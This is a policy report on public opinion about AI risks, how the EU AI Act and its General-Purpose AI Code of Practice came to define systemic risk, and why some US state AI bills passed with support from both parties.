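Public concern about an AI harm may depend less on its subject than on whether it has an identifiable victim. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read one of several stories about AI risks. Every story raised concern, but stories with an identifiable victim raised it more than stories built on statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid. Trippenbach and colleagues see the same pattern in search data. Searches for "AI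 regulation" stayed near zero through the open letters and summits of 2023, and rose only in late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

Direct experience with AI may change opinions less than factual information does. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) reports an experiment by Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv, who had more than 1,500 workers take tasks from either a human manager or an algorithm. Weeks later, that experience had hardly affected the workers' views on government use of AI, while factual information shifted them significantly. However, a short job under an algorithm is a mild experience, and a wrongful dismissal might well change views more.

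### What worries the British public in 2026

Jobs dominate current British opinion on AI. Euronews (2026) reports that in a King's College London poll from April 2026, seven in ten people worried about the economic effects of AI job losses, and more than half expected widespread unemployment. Opinium surveyed 2,000 adults, with separate samples of young people, students and employers. Compare the Cloud's *UK public fears AI will mostly benefit investors and large companies* reports that 48% of the employers thought AI would create at least as many jobs as it displaced, compared with 17% of the public. One in five adults and one in three students expected job losses fast enough to cause civil unrest.

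The poll was about the future of work, so it cannot show whether people worry more about job losses than about extinction or deepfakes. Two-thirds of respondents favoured regulating AI companies closely even if that slows innovation. Computing's *UK public gripped by fear over AI's impact on jobs* attributes the fear to AI companies' own warnings, but a single poll cannot show what caused it.

Support for regulation in the abstract is higher still. Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* reports that 89% of the British public think independent regulation of AI is important and 82% want mandatory safety testing, and it describes a growing disconnect between the public and the government. But politicians can ignore a popular policy quite safely if few people will vote on it. When the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025, AI came below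 war, climate change and unemployment on their list of important problems.

### What newspapers and Congress attend to

To measure institutional attention, researchers have to count what institutions publish. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected 31,252 articles about AI published by 115 news sites in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to identify the harms and sort them by type. Socioeconomic and environmental risks appeared most often. In the United States, left-leaning outlets also covered these most often, while right-leaning outlets most often covered malicious use.

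That pattern does not suggest that the press was fixated on extinction, even though the period includes the 2023 open letters. But a total for nearly three years cannot show whether coverage of present harms fell after those letters. The researchers could also retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they identified, partly because of paywalls, so some prominent newspapers may be missing.

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, asked whether the public's attention to AI leads that of Congress. The data cover 2017 to 2019 and comprise 4.9 million public Twitter messages with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. Schiff used lists of keywords to identify three frames: innovation, ethics (which includes bias, transparency and safety) and competition with other countries. In simplified form, the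 main model is

Congress_t = α + β × Public_t + u_t

Congress_t and Public_t are the numbers of messages in week t, and u_t is an error term that may depend on earlier weeks. The table shows the expected change in congressional messages when public messages rise by one standard deviation, a typical week-to-week swing.

| Frame | Extra messages from Congress | Usual weekly number | Increase | p-value |
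|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI messages | 1.49 | 6.66 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 0.46 | 2.28 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 0.26 | 1.98 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.03 | 0.81 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

When the public posted more about AI, so did members of Congress, while a similar rise in congressional posts went with only 2.4% more public messages. A second model, which included the newspaper and measured effects over the following weeks, gave similar results. Public messages accounted for 9 to 10% of the variation in congressional attention. Schiff concludes that the public leads Congress on AI in general and on innovation, but has no special influence on ethics.

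The ethics result is less certain than that conclusion suggests. Members of Congress posted only about two messages a week on ethics, too few to detect a moderate effect reliably, and the estimate of 13.1% is not trivial. The trend over the three years is a stronger reason to doubt that the public led Congress to the subject. Ethics grew from almost none of Congress's AI messages to about half, but only from 5 or 6% to 8% of the public's. Members probably picked it up elsewhere, such as from academics, advocacy groups or the press.

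People who post with the hashtag #AI are not typical of the public, and many of them presumably work in technology. Schiff also warns that outside events could have influenced both groups in the same week. The data end three years before ChatGPT and have no separate catastrophic-risk frame, so they can't be used to test the distraction hypothesis.

State laws give only limited support to the hypothesis that attention to catastrophe displaces legislation on other AI harms. States kept passing deepfake laws as they began to regulate frontier models. Broad discrimination law did collapse, as the hypothesis would predict, but the best-known retreats were in Colorado and Virginia, which have no frontier-model laws. California has one, and it went on to restrict automated dismissals in 2026. If the hypothesis were right, discrimination laws should have failed mostly in states where legislators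 took up catastrophe. A national debate could still have weakened discrimination bills everywhere, but counts of state laws would not reveal that effect.

### Mobilising voters and persuading officials

Officials may not respond to a frame the way voters do. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff studied state legislators' responses in a 2023 field experiment that sent them either narratives or expert information about AI. The experiment measured what interests legislators but doesn't show how they would vote.

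The extinction message has done better with some politicians than with the public. The campaign group ControlAI, which has only a handful of staff and warns that AI could wipe out humanity, has persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. A lobbyist in a private meeting has time to go through an argument and answer objections. Ministers can also see classified evidence, and their job includes preparing for disasters that most people never think about.

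Job losses worry more people than almost any other AI harm, yet none of the main categories of AI law in 2025 and 2026 concerns them. No single company causes unemployment, and remedies such as retraining or a levy on firms that replace staff are expensive. The focus groups run by Trippenbach and colleagues suggest another reason. Participants cared a great deal about their jobs but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility, so they rarely connected the worry to politics. Child safety is easier to legislate on because parents can name the product and legislators can restrict it cheaply.

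Persuading officials privately works best when few voters are paying attention, but that is also when industry lobbyists have the most influence. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore want campaigners to build public pressure around jobs and children, and they expect this pressure to also produce structural measures against larger risks. That expectation is the least certain part of their plan, because parents who campaign about chatbots may well win a statute like SB 243 but no legislation on weapons.

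## How the European Union's definition of AI risk changed while the AI Act was made

EU institutions changed their definition of AI risk several times while making the AI Act. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, began in 2021 with dangerous uses of AI, such as biased hiring tools. By the end of 2023, lawmakers had added the most capable models, whatever people used them for. In 2025, experts appointed by the Commission decided which dangers the developers of those models would always have to assess.

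### Uses of AI, regulated like products

In mid-2018, 52 academics, computer scientists and lawyers met in a Brussels hotel to advise EU officials on AI. They discussed facial recognition, privacy and gaps in existing law, the Deccan Herald reported in December 2023. In 2020, policymakers decided to regulate how people used AI rather than the underlying technology, because they considered AI neither good nor bad in itself.

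The Commission's proposal of April 2021 followed that decision. It would ban a few uses, set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones such as hiring and school admissions, and require people to disclose deepfakes. A spam filter and a hiring tool might run on similar software, but only the hiring tool would count as high-risk. The proposal placed few requirements on the underlying models.

The EU's powers also influenced this definition. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) explain in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that the main legal basis was the treaty article that lets the EU harmonise rules for its single market. In their account, the proposal mainly aimed to harmonise the rules for adopting and using AI across that market, so the Commission's purpose was economic as well as protective. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so the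 Commission wrote something close to a product-safety law, in which a company checks its product against set requirements before selling it. Civil-society groups and some academics objected that this approach neglected harms to individuals and groups.

### General-purpose AI before ChatGPT

Critics spotted the proposal's main gap within months. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who advised the Commission, returned a draft with 20 pages of comments. He later said that anything missing from the list of high-risk applications would not count, and that the list left out most AI systems. In the public consultation of August 2021, the Future of Life Institute and others warned that the proposal did not address general-purpose AI, according to *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026). Uuk is not a neutral source, because the institute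 lobbied on the Act and Uuk, its head of European policy and research, helped shape the provisions on general-purpose AI.

The 2021 proposal listed high-risk uses of AI, but a general-purpose model has no single use. Suppose a recruitment firm builds a screening tool on another company's language model. Under the proposal, the tool would be high-risk and the firm would have to manage the tool's biases. But those biases might come from training data that only the model's developer can inspect, and the developer would have no similar duty to manage them.

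National governments began to address this in the Council. Slovenia suggested during its Council presidency in late 2021 that general-purpose AI might need separate treatment, and France developed the idea during its presidency in 2022. The governments agreed a common text in December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release. The release did not prompt the text, which they had been working on for a year. The text extended high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that people might put to high-risk uses, and left the Commission to settle the details later. The Council therefore still defined risk by how a system was used, but it gave the developer some of the responsibility.

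### From foundation models to systemic risk

The European Parliament was still working on its position when ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in January 2023. Dragoș Tudorache, one of its lead negotiators, had already argued that the law must cover such models, and said the chatbot had revealed a "blind spot". The position Parliament adopted in June included duties for the developers of "foundation models". According to the Berkman Klein Center's *The EU AI Act*, developers would have had to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights before release, limit energy use and register their models in an EU database. Makers of generative models would also have had to guard against unlawful content and summarize the copyrighted material in their training data.

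Most of these duties came from the present-harm side of the debate. According to Gstrein and colleagues, Kai Zenner, an adviser to one member of Parliament, explained that regulating models would let developers deal with problems such as language bias early, whatever the final application. Parliament also added democracy, the rule of law and the environment to the interests that developers must protect. The Berkman Klein Center worried that such a broad law would have little effect on any one of these interests. More than 150 executives, from companies including Siemens, Airbus and Renault, warned in an open letter that the rules would damage Europe's competitiveness.

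Negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission then had to agree on one text. Spain, which held the Council presidency, proposed stricter duties for more powerful models. France, Germany and Italy resisted in November 2023. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, according to Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). They also wanted no penalties at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023). Developers would have published "model cards" describing their models.

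France, Germany and Italy defended their position by returning to the Commission's original definition of risk. In a joint paper quoted by TechInformed, they argued that the risks came from how people applied AI, not from the technology. If so, most duties should fall on the companies that apply a model, and few on the company that trains it. France and Germany also had prominent AI developers to protect, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed the governments' change of position to pressure from domestic AI companies. Commercial interest best explains the timing, because the argument about applications was three years old and France had itself pressed for separate rules on general-purpose AI in 2022.

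The Commission proposed a compromise that kept tiered duties but weakened them overall. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after a 36-hour session. The Act now had two tracks, one for high-risk uses and one for general-purpose models, with extra duties for models that pose systemic risk. The final text merged the separate category of foundation models into "general-purpose AI". The Future of Life Institute had recommended a single broad category in a position paper, but this does not prove that its lobbying caused the change.

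According to *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025), the negotiators also took Recital 110 of the Act almost entirely from the Hiroshima Code, a code of conduct that the G7 countries had agreed that October. Laura Caroli helped to write the Act as a parliamentary adviser. The recital, an introductory passage that explains systemic risk, lists major accidents and threats to public security, but also harmful bias, discrimination and loss of privacy.

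Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council did so in May. Gstrein and colleagues call the Act a "hybrid" because most of it still concerns product safety, while the bans and some other provisions protect fundamental rights.

### Risk language in EU documents and the press

While lawmakers were rewriting the Act, the language used to describe risk also shifted in other documents. *Post-GPT Policy* (Kajava, Öhman and colleagues, 2025) used computer analysis of text and close reading to study EU policy documents and media articles. The study was organised around two events, the spread of general-purpose AI after ChatGPT and the introduction of the AI Act. Writers emphasised cybersecurity, the unequal distribution of computing resources between regions, education and AI literacy, and risks that occur at scale.

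The Act's rules on systemic risk refer to cybersecurity and scale but not to the uneven distribution of computing resources, perhaps because that is a complaint about Europe's economic position which no duty on a model developer would fix. These parallels do not show that journalists' language led to the rules, since journalists and lawmakers were reacting to the same new products.

*Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025), which used software to sort EU policy texts into topics, found that they moved from ethical aspirations to legal compliance. The later texts focus on documentation, risk assessment and enforcement, with less on the environment and the future of work. Much of this change arose because the earlier texts were non-binding reports by an expert group, while the later ones were the Act itself and guidelines for applying it.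 Even so, job losses, which worry the public more than almost any other effect of AI, received less attention once officials were writing enforceable rules.

The press became more worried about AI after ChatGPT's release, though not mainly about catastrophe. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), two people independently classified 400 sentences about danger from articles, half published before the release and half after. The share that presented AI as the source of the danger rose from 35% to 64% by one person's count and from 31% to 67.5% by the other's. Sentences about particular applications, such as fraud, seemed to account for the rise. The articles were not specifically European, but *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) similarly found more emphasis on short-term risks in Sweden's public debate after ChatGPT and little discussion of long-term ones. Press coverage alone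 is therefore unlikely to explain why EU rules for advanced models came to concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

### Four compulsory risks

That concentration came from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks but doesn't explain how, so the Commission's AI Office had independent experts write a voluntary code. Nearly 1,000 companies, academics and civil-society organisations took part in the consultation. The Code appeared on 10 July 2025, and more than 20 companies signed it, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta declined to sign, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the list of risks.

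The experts published three drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice before the final version. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Releases First Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) and Mondaq's *European AI Office Publishes First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describe the first draft. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues trace the changes up to the third.

| Version | Compulsory risks | Other risks |
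|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; large-scale discrimination | "Additional" |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Discrimination still compulsory | "Additional" |
| Third draft, March 2025 | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | "Optional", including discrimination, privacy and child sexual abuse material |
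| Final Code, July 2025 | Same four | Companies consider five broad types of risk and decide which are systemic |

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives the final definitions. The weapons and cyberattack categories include models that significantly lower the barriers for attackers or increase the damage they could do. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Harmful manipulation means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions. Automated AI research is still included as a possible source of loss of control.

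For each of these risks, a company has to develop scenarios of how harm could happen, test the model, estimate the risk and decide whether it is acceptable. If it is not, the company must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. It must finish this process before putting the model on the market.

Companies must also draw up a list of other possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples they have to draw on include discrimination, privacy, mental health, the environment, concentration of power and non-consensual intimate images. They then decide which of these meet the definition of systemic risk. Writing ∨ for "or" and ∧ for "and", the rule is:

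Full assessment = Listed ∨ (Specific ∧ Significant ∧ Scalable)

A risk that is not one of the four therefore has to pass all three tests in the Act's definition. Suppose a new model summarises job applications and describes women's experience less favourably than men's. The effect could reach millions of applicants, so it might easily meet the tests for impact and scale. But if older and weaker models have the same bias, the company can argue that it is not specific to advanced capabilities and so fails the remaining test.

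Three of the four compulsory risks closely match the three routes to catastrophe in California's SB 53, which became law two months later. The Act defines systemic risk much more broadly than California defines catastrophic risk, but companies that follow the Code must do their most thorough work on nearly the same dangers. The Code doesn't change the Act, though. Following the Code doesn't conclusively prove compliance, and companies that haven't signed it still have to satisfy the Act's definition.

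### The dispute over discrimination and other rights

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organisation, was already dissatisfied with the first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which covered discrimination only if it was "large-scale". CDT (2024) wanted the drafters to remove that condition. It also wanted them to justify the weight they gave to theoretical but potentially catastrophic risks by explicitly estimating how likely and how severe they were. In *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs wrote that they had sought compromises between developers and civil society.

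The third draft lost much of civil society's support. In *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a group of organisations protested to Henna Virkkunen, the responsible Commission vice-president, that the draft had made fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and intimate-image abuse voluntary matters. Eight people who had negotiated the Act, from parties of the left, centre and right, wrote to her separately to say that lawmakers had never intended this.

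Both sides relied on the Act's definition of systemic risk. It begins with "a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and the drafters treated those words as a condition that every risk must meet. The negotiators replied that capabilities and reach determine which models fall under the rules. They argued that the developer of any such model must assess all the systemic risks it poses, including those to fundamental rights. The definition's opening words support the drafters' reading. Recital 110 supports the negotiators' reading because it names bias, discrimination and privacy, but recitals only help to interpret a law and create no duties. The Court of Justice would have to settle the question.

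Discrimination may qualify even on the drafters' reading. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) cites research on African-American English in which larger models understood the dialect better but could also be more prejudiced against its speakers. If greater capability makes a bias worse or harder to detect, the bias is at least partly specific to advanced models.

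The drafters also argued that other rules deal better with the optional risks, such as the AI Act's own rules for high-risk systems, data-protection law, and the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms. CDT found gaps in each. The high-risk rules apply to finished systems, and many systems built on an advanced model are not high-risk. Even when a system is high-risk, its provider only has to manage risks that it can reasonably reduce through its own design or by giving users information, and it may be unable to reduce a bias inside somebody else's model in these ways. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The drafters' argument therefore looks weak for harms that originate in a model, though it is stronger for a hiring tool that an employer can test.

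It is harder to establish why the list shrank. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues blame pressure from companies. They report that a participant at a workshop on the Code spoke of reducing requirements so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. WITNESS's *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* makes a similar accusation about the final version. Both accusations come from people who lost the argument, and a remark at a workshop does not prove that companies chose the four risks.

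Safety researchers are the other likely influence. Yoshua Bengio, who has warned prominently about catastrophic risk, chaired one of the groups that wrote the chapter. Tech Policy Press' *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* describes AI safety debates as an influence on both the chapter and the Act's treatment of systemic risk. But Bengio also edited the *International AI Safety Report*, which covers bias, privacy and the environment, so researchers' beliefs alone do not explain the short list either.

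Companies and safety researchers may have found the same four compulsory risks acceptable for different reasons. Leading developers already tested for several of them under their own safety policies, so making the tests compulsory burdened them less than a new duty to assess discrimination would have. Safety researchers also gained from the Code. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* argues that it goes beyond existing practice by requiring companies to consider specific types of risk. Civil-society groups had less to offer either side, and the four risks stayed the same from March to July despite their protests.

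### A broken law or an adaptable procedure

Many observers concluded from ChatGPT that the law was badly designed. Svenja Hahn, a member of Parliament who worked on the Act, said in 2023 that lawmakers would "always be lagging behind the speed of technology". AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an argument that generative AI differs from the systems the Act was written for because people use it in changing contexts and on an unprecedented scale. Rangone and Megale go further in *Risks Without Rights*, suggesting that classifying risks in advance may itself make a law obsolete. They think language models have already shown this.

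Uuk replies that stakeholders identified the gap in 2021, that the Council had begun to fill it before ChatGPT became popular, and that Parliament and the final negotiations completed the work. On this view, the multi-stage procedure gave lawmakers several chances to correct the first draft. The dates support Uuk on the Council and contradict the claim that nobody in Brussels had thought about general-purpose AI.

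It is unclear whether the procedure would have produced similar rules without ChatGPT. The Council's text was modest, and Uuk accepts that the chatbot made the problem politically impossible to ignore. The Berkman Klein Center called the timing "fortunate" and asked how often lawmakers could count on such timing. If ChatGPT had appeared in the summer of 2024, the Act would already have been final. Lawmakers could still have amended it, as they later did through the Digital Omnibus, but they would have needed a new proposal and a new majority.

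The original definition was therefore inadequate, and the procedure let lawmakers correct it while the Act was still being negotiated. Uuk also counts the Code as evidence of adaptability, because experts can update it without reopening the Act. But that flexibility let appointed experts decide a question that the Act's negotiators thought they had already agreed on. The Code left some harms to companies' judgement, including non-consensual intimate images. After the Grok scandal, which began about six months later, elected lawmakers added a ban to the Act.

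## Why some state AI bills pass: problem definition, party control and state capacity

Idaho's legislators redefined the risk addressed by an AI bill in 19 days. On 8 February 2019 they introduced a ban on biased software in bail decisions, and by 27 February they had replaced it with a rule about access to records. Nobody in either chamber voted against the final text. EU lawmakers took more than two years to redefine AI risk in the much longer AI Act.

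Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, ask why early AI bills in American states often won votes from both parties. They attribute this to AI's newness, which let sponsors choose how to define the problem. The rival explanation is that party control and state wealth determined which bills passed, however sponsors defined the problem.

### Subsystem shopping and venue shopping

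Jacobson and colleagues introduced the term "subsystem shopping" for choosing the policy area in which to place an issue, as distinct from venue shopping, which is choosing an institution. Each policy area has its own interest groups, arguments, usual remedies and party loyalties, and an issue placed there tends to acquire them.

A campaign group that wants limits on facial recognition can leave the state legislature for a city council or a court, which is called venue shopping. It can also stay in the legislature but argue about pupils' privacy instead of policing, which is called subsystem shopping. The same members vote, but different witnesses testify and party positions on crime matter less.

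The two tactics overlap, because a bill's subject often determines which committee hears it. In 2021 an Illinois bill on AI in hiring passed the House committee on cybersecurity 12 to 0 (Illinois General Assembly, *House Committee Roll Call*, 2021). The Senate Judiciary Committee then approved it 6 to 3 (Illinois General Assembly, *Senate Committee Vote*, 2021). The two committees had different members, so the policy area may not explain the closer Senate vote.

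Jacobson and colleagues examine four things that can set the parties against each other: the choice of policy area, the definition of the problem, the legal tool, and the groups that take part. They follow all four through five bills, which they treat as four cases.

| Bill | Problem that sponsors stressed | Main duty | Final votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho HB 118, 2019 | Secret workings of bail software | Open the records | House 60–0, Senate 33–0 |
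| Illinois HB 2557, 2019 | Applicants not told about AI | Give notice, get consent | Senate 58–0 |
| Illinois HB 53, 2021 | Racial bias in hiring | Report applicants' race | House 112–5, Senate 43–11 |
| Colorado SB 21-169, 2021 | Discrimination by insurers | Do not unfairly discriminate | House 41–23, Senate 19–13 |
| Colorado SB 22-113, 2022 | Several, including racial bias | Give notice before using facial recognition | House 53–12, Senate 28–7 |

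### Idaho: from bias to transparency

Courts in Idaho were using software to estimate whether a defendant would miss a court date or commit another crime if released before trial. Greg Chaney, a Republican, and Cherie Buckner-Webb, a Democrat, sponsored a bill that local television presented as a measure against racial bias (KTVB's *Bipartisan bill seeks to prevent racial bias in criminal risk-assessment*). As introduced, the bill barred public bodies from using such a tool until testing showed it to be "free of bias" (Idaho Legislature, *House Bill No. 118*, 2019). The tool had to "predict successfully at the same rate" for people in legally protected groups as for everyone else, and its errors had to be balanced between them.

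That definition is hard to apply because the bill did not specify whether "predict successfully" refers to all of a tool's predictions or only to its warnings that someone will miss court or reoffend. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 defendants, and 500 people in group A and 200 in group B would miss court or reoffend. The tool correctly flags 80% of these people in each group and wrongly flags 20% of the others, so its error rates are the same for both groups. In group A it flags 400 people correctly and 100 wrongly, so 80% of its warnings are right. In group B it flags 160 correctly and 160 wrongly, so only half are right. The tool would pass if the phrase refers to all its predictions, 80% of which are right in both groups, but fail if it refers only to its warnings.

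Opponents also attacked the premise. At the committee hearing, Representative Hartgen denied that the tools were racially biased. Mark Manweiler, speaking for the state's criminal defence lawyers, said that cash bail was already unfair to poor defendants and that the bill would delay reform over a theoretical problem. Chaney and his main ally, Jeff Clayton of the American Bail Coalition, then focused more on secrecy, arguing that nobody outside the companies could see how the software weighed each factor.

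The committee narrowly approved the bill. Chaney then moved the Idaho Legislature's *House Amendment to H.B. No. 118* (2019), which replaced the whole text, including the bias test, with rules on transparency. The enacted version, the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118, As Amended, As Amended in the Senate* (2019), lets the public inspect the records used to build and validate a tool. Defendants can review the calculations behind their own scores, and companies cannot use trade secrecy to withhold the records in court. The House passed the amended bill by 66 to 2, the Senate by 33 to 0, and the House again by 60 to 0, according to LegiScan's page on the bill, *ID H0118* (2019).

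Supporters also shifted the debate over the bill away from criminal justice. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) described a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health-insurance programme for people on low incomes. This interested legislators who had opposed the bill, because the debate was now about how the state uses technology on its citizens rather than about bail.

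Commercial interest could also explain much of this result. The American Bail Coalition represents bail bond insurers, which lose business when courts release defendants without bail. Clayton helped draft and amend the bill. Republicans who usually resist regulation may have supported it because it protected an established industry from software that threatened it. The full House never voted on the original text, so nobody knows how many votes the bias definition would have lost.

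### Illinois: from notice to race reporting

Under a 2019 Illinois law, employers who use AI to analyse video interviews must tell applicants beforehand, explain how the software works and obtain consent. All 19 Republican senators voted for it (LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2019)). The bill cleared its House committee without debate, and two representatives of the Chamber of Commerce registered their support. Businesses may have liked the law because it implied that AI interviews were acceptable and required little of employers.

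Two years later, the Illinois General Assembly amended the law with *Public Act 102-0047* (2021). An employer that relies "solely" on AI to choose whom to interview in person must report the race and ethnicity of the applicants it selects and rejects, and a state department checks the figures for bias. The amendment had no enforcement provisions, and an employer could apparently avoid the requirement by having a person review the software's choices. Some Republicans still called it an unacceptable burden on small businesses.

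Jacobson and colleagues see an emerging partisan divide here, but it was mild. The House passed the amendment by 112 to 5 on its consent calendar, a list normally reserved for uncontroversial bills, as LegiScan's *IL HB0053* (2021) shows. Keith Wheeler, a Republican, defended it in committee as "dipping our toe in the water". The 11 Senate votes against it are better evidence of a change, since no senator had opposed the 2019 law. The amendment introduced both the subject of race and new paperwork, so either could have caused the change.

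### Colorado: insurance and facial recognition

Colorado's 2021 bill concerned insurers' use of algorithms and outside data about their customers. The Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021) summarises it as a ban on unfair discrimination based on race, sex, disability and other characteristics, with the insurance commissioner writing the rules for algorithms. All 25 sponsors were Democrats, and the Senate approved the final version 19 to 13 (LegiScan's *CO SB169* (2021)). Twelve civil-rights, consumer and economic-justice groups testified for the bill, but no academics testified. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed it or asked for large exemptions.

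Jacobson and colleagues describe the law as self-testing and self-reporting without enforcement, which makes it sound weaker than it is. The Consumer Federation of America said in *Colorado Bill to Address Discriminatory Insurance Pricing Heads to Governor Polis's Desk* (2021) that insurers would have to change their practices if their algorithms led to unfair discrimination, so Republicans could object to that requirement as well as to the paperwork.

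Colorado's 2022 facial recognition bill set up a task force, required public agencies to give notice before using the technology, and temporarily stopped public schools from signing new contracts for it, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Facial Recognition* (2022). Republican senators split seven to seven (LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2022)), and the House vote was 53 to 12 (LegiScan's *CO SB113* (2022)). Six academics supported the bill. The only two witnesses against it were a security trade association and Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition. The association of police chiefs, whose members would use the technology, favoured a pause on buying more of it.

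In the same committee, at least one Republican, Senator Liston, voted against the insurance bill (Colorado General Assembly, *Vote Summary*, 2021) and, nine months later, for the facial recognition bill (Colorado General Assembly, *Vote Summary*, 2022). The second vote only sent the bill on to another committee, but a fixed dislike of AI regulation would not explain the change.

Colorado is the most useful of the comparisons because party control and the state's resources hardly changed between the two sessions. It still does not isolate the effect of how each bill defined the problem, because the bills differed in other ways. The facial recognition bill restricted government, which small-government conservatives may prefer to restricting private companies, as the insurance bill did. The insurance bill also faced a united industry, while the facial recognition bill faced two isolated opponents.

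### What 129 legislators said

Jacobson and colleagues emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states completed the survey, a response rate of about 2%. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators. Nobody from California or Texas took part.

Legislators in both parties were worried. Of those who answered, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. When asked to choose between two statements, 73% said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, and the rest said they were fairly easy to address. They disagreed more about tools and particular uses.

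| Question | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Prefer formal government regulation | 67% | 38% |
| Prefer oversight and incentives without formal regulation | 33% | 53% |
| Prefer industry self-regulation | 0% | 8% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in policing | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
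| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving cars | 28% | 31% |

The policing and weapons figures fit the idea that the politics of AI in a given area follow the existing politics of that area. The evidence of agreement between the parties is weaker, because only about 43 Democrats replied. The margin of error on a percentage for Democrats is therefore roughly 15 points, and the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference between the parties. Legislators who answer an email about AI policy are probably also more interested in it than their colleagues. Even so, the 29-point gap on formal regulation is large enough to take seriously.

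Both parties ranked academics second among the groups worth hearing from on AI's ethical implications. This ranking is consistent with the Colorado hearings, although academics may choose to testify on bills that already have broad support.

### The price of agreement

Jacobson and colleagues conclude that sponsors win wider support by defining an AI problem as new and technical, such as secrecy, than by tying it to an old dispute, such as racial justice. Bills that impose only light duties also win wider support. But a bill that passes under the narrower definition may not address the original harm.

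Idaho's law does not forbid biased pretrial tools. If a county's software wrongly flags twice as many defendants from one racial group as from another, the county can comply by opening the records. The ACLU of Idaho's *2019 -- HB 118 AA Pretrial Risk Assessment Algorithm* (2019) had supported the bill because such tools kept people of colour in jail at higher rates. Defence lawyers can now use the records to look for bias and challenge a score, but this takes money and expertise that many defendants awaiting trial lack. The original bill would have required the state to show that a tool was free of bias before using it.

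Illinois's notice rule has the same weakness. Mary Flowers, a Democratic representative, warned that notice might do nothing about discrimination while giving employers cover to use the software. Jacobson and colleagues call this kind of agreement between the parties a "pseudo-consensus". Democrats may vote for a weak law as a first step, while Republicans may vote for it to prevent further legislation. Illinois added a reporting duty in 2021, which suggests that the Democrats' hope was reasonable, but that step took two years and produced only data.

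The research's biggest limit is that it covers only enacted bills. Jacobson and colleagues found 19 AI measures enacted between 2019 and 2022, six of which regulated the use of AI, and they studied five of those six. If defining a problem as racial bias makes bills fail, the failed bills are missing from the sample. The insurance bill shows that bills defining a problem this way can pass when one party has the votes. Cases like Virginia's later discrimination bill, which a Republican governor vetoed, would test the theory properly. The cases studied also date from before most legislators had heard of ChatGPT.

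### Party, wealth and the economy

Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, identified 181 AI bills from 2018 to 2022, including those that failed. States enacted 27 of them. The study also modelled which states adopted AI laws and when. States where Democrats controlled the whole government were somewhat more likely to adopt them, although the result was significant only at the 10% level. The average ideology of the legislature made no clear difference.

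They also analysed more than 1,700 individual votes. On consumer-protection bills, Democrats had an estimated 99.8% chance of voting yes and Republicans 84%. On other AI bills, mostly about economic development, there was no clear party difference. Most Republicans therefore supported even the bills that divided the parties, though these votes may overstate their support because leaders seldom schedule a final vote they expect to lose.

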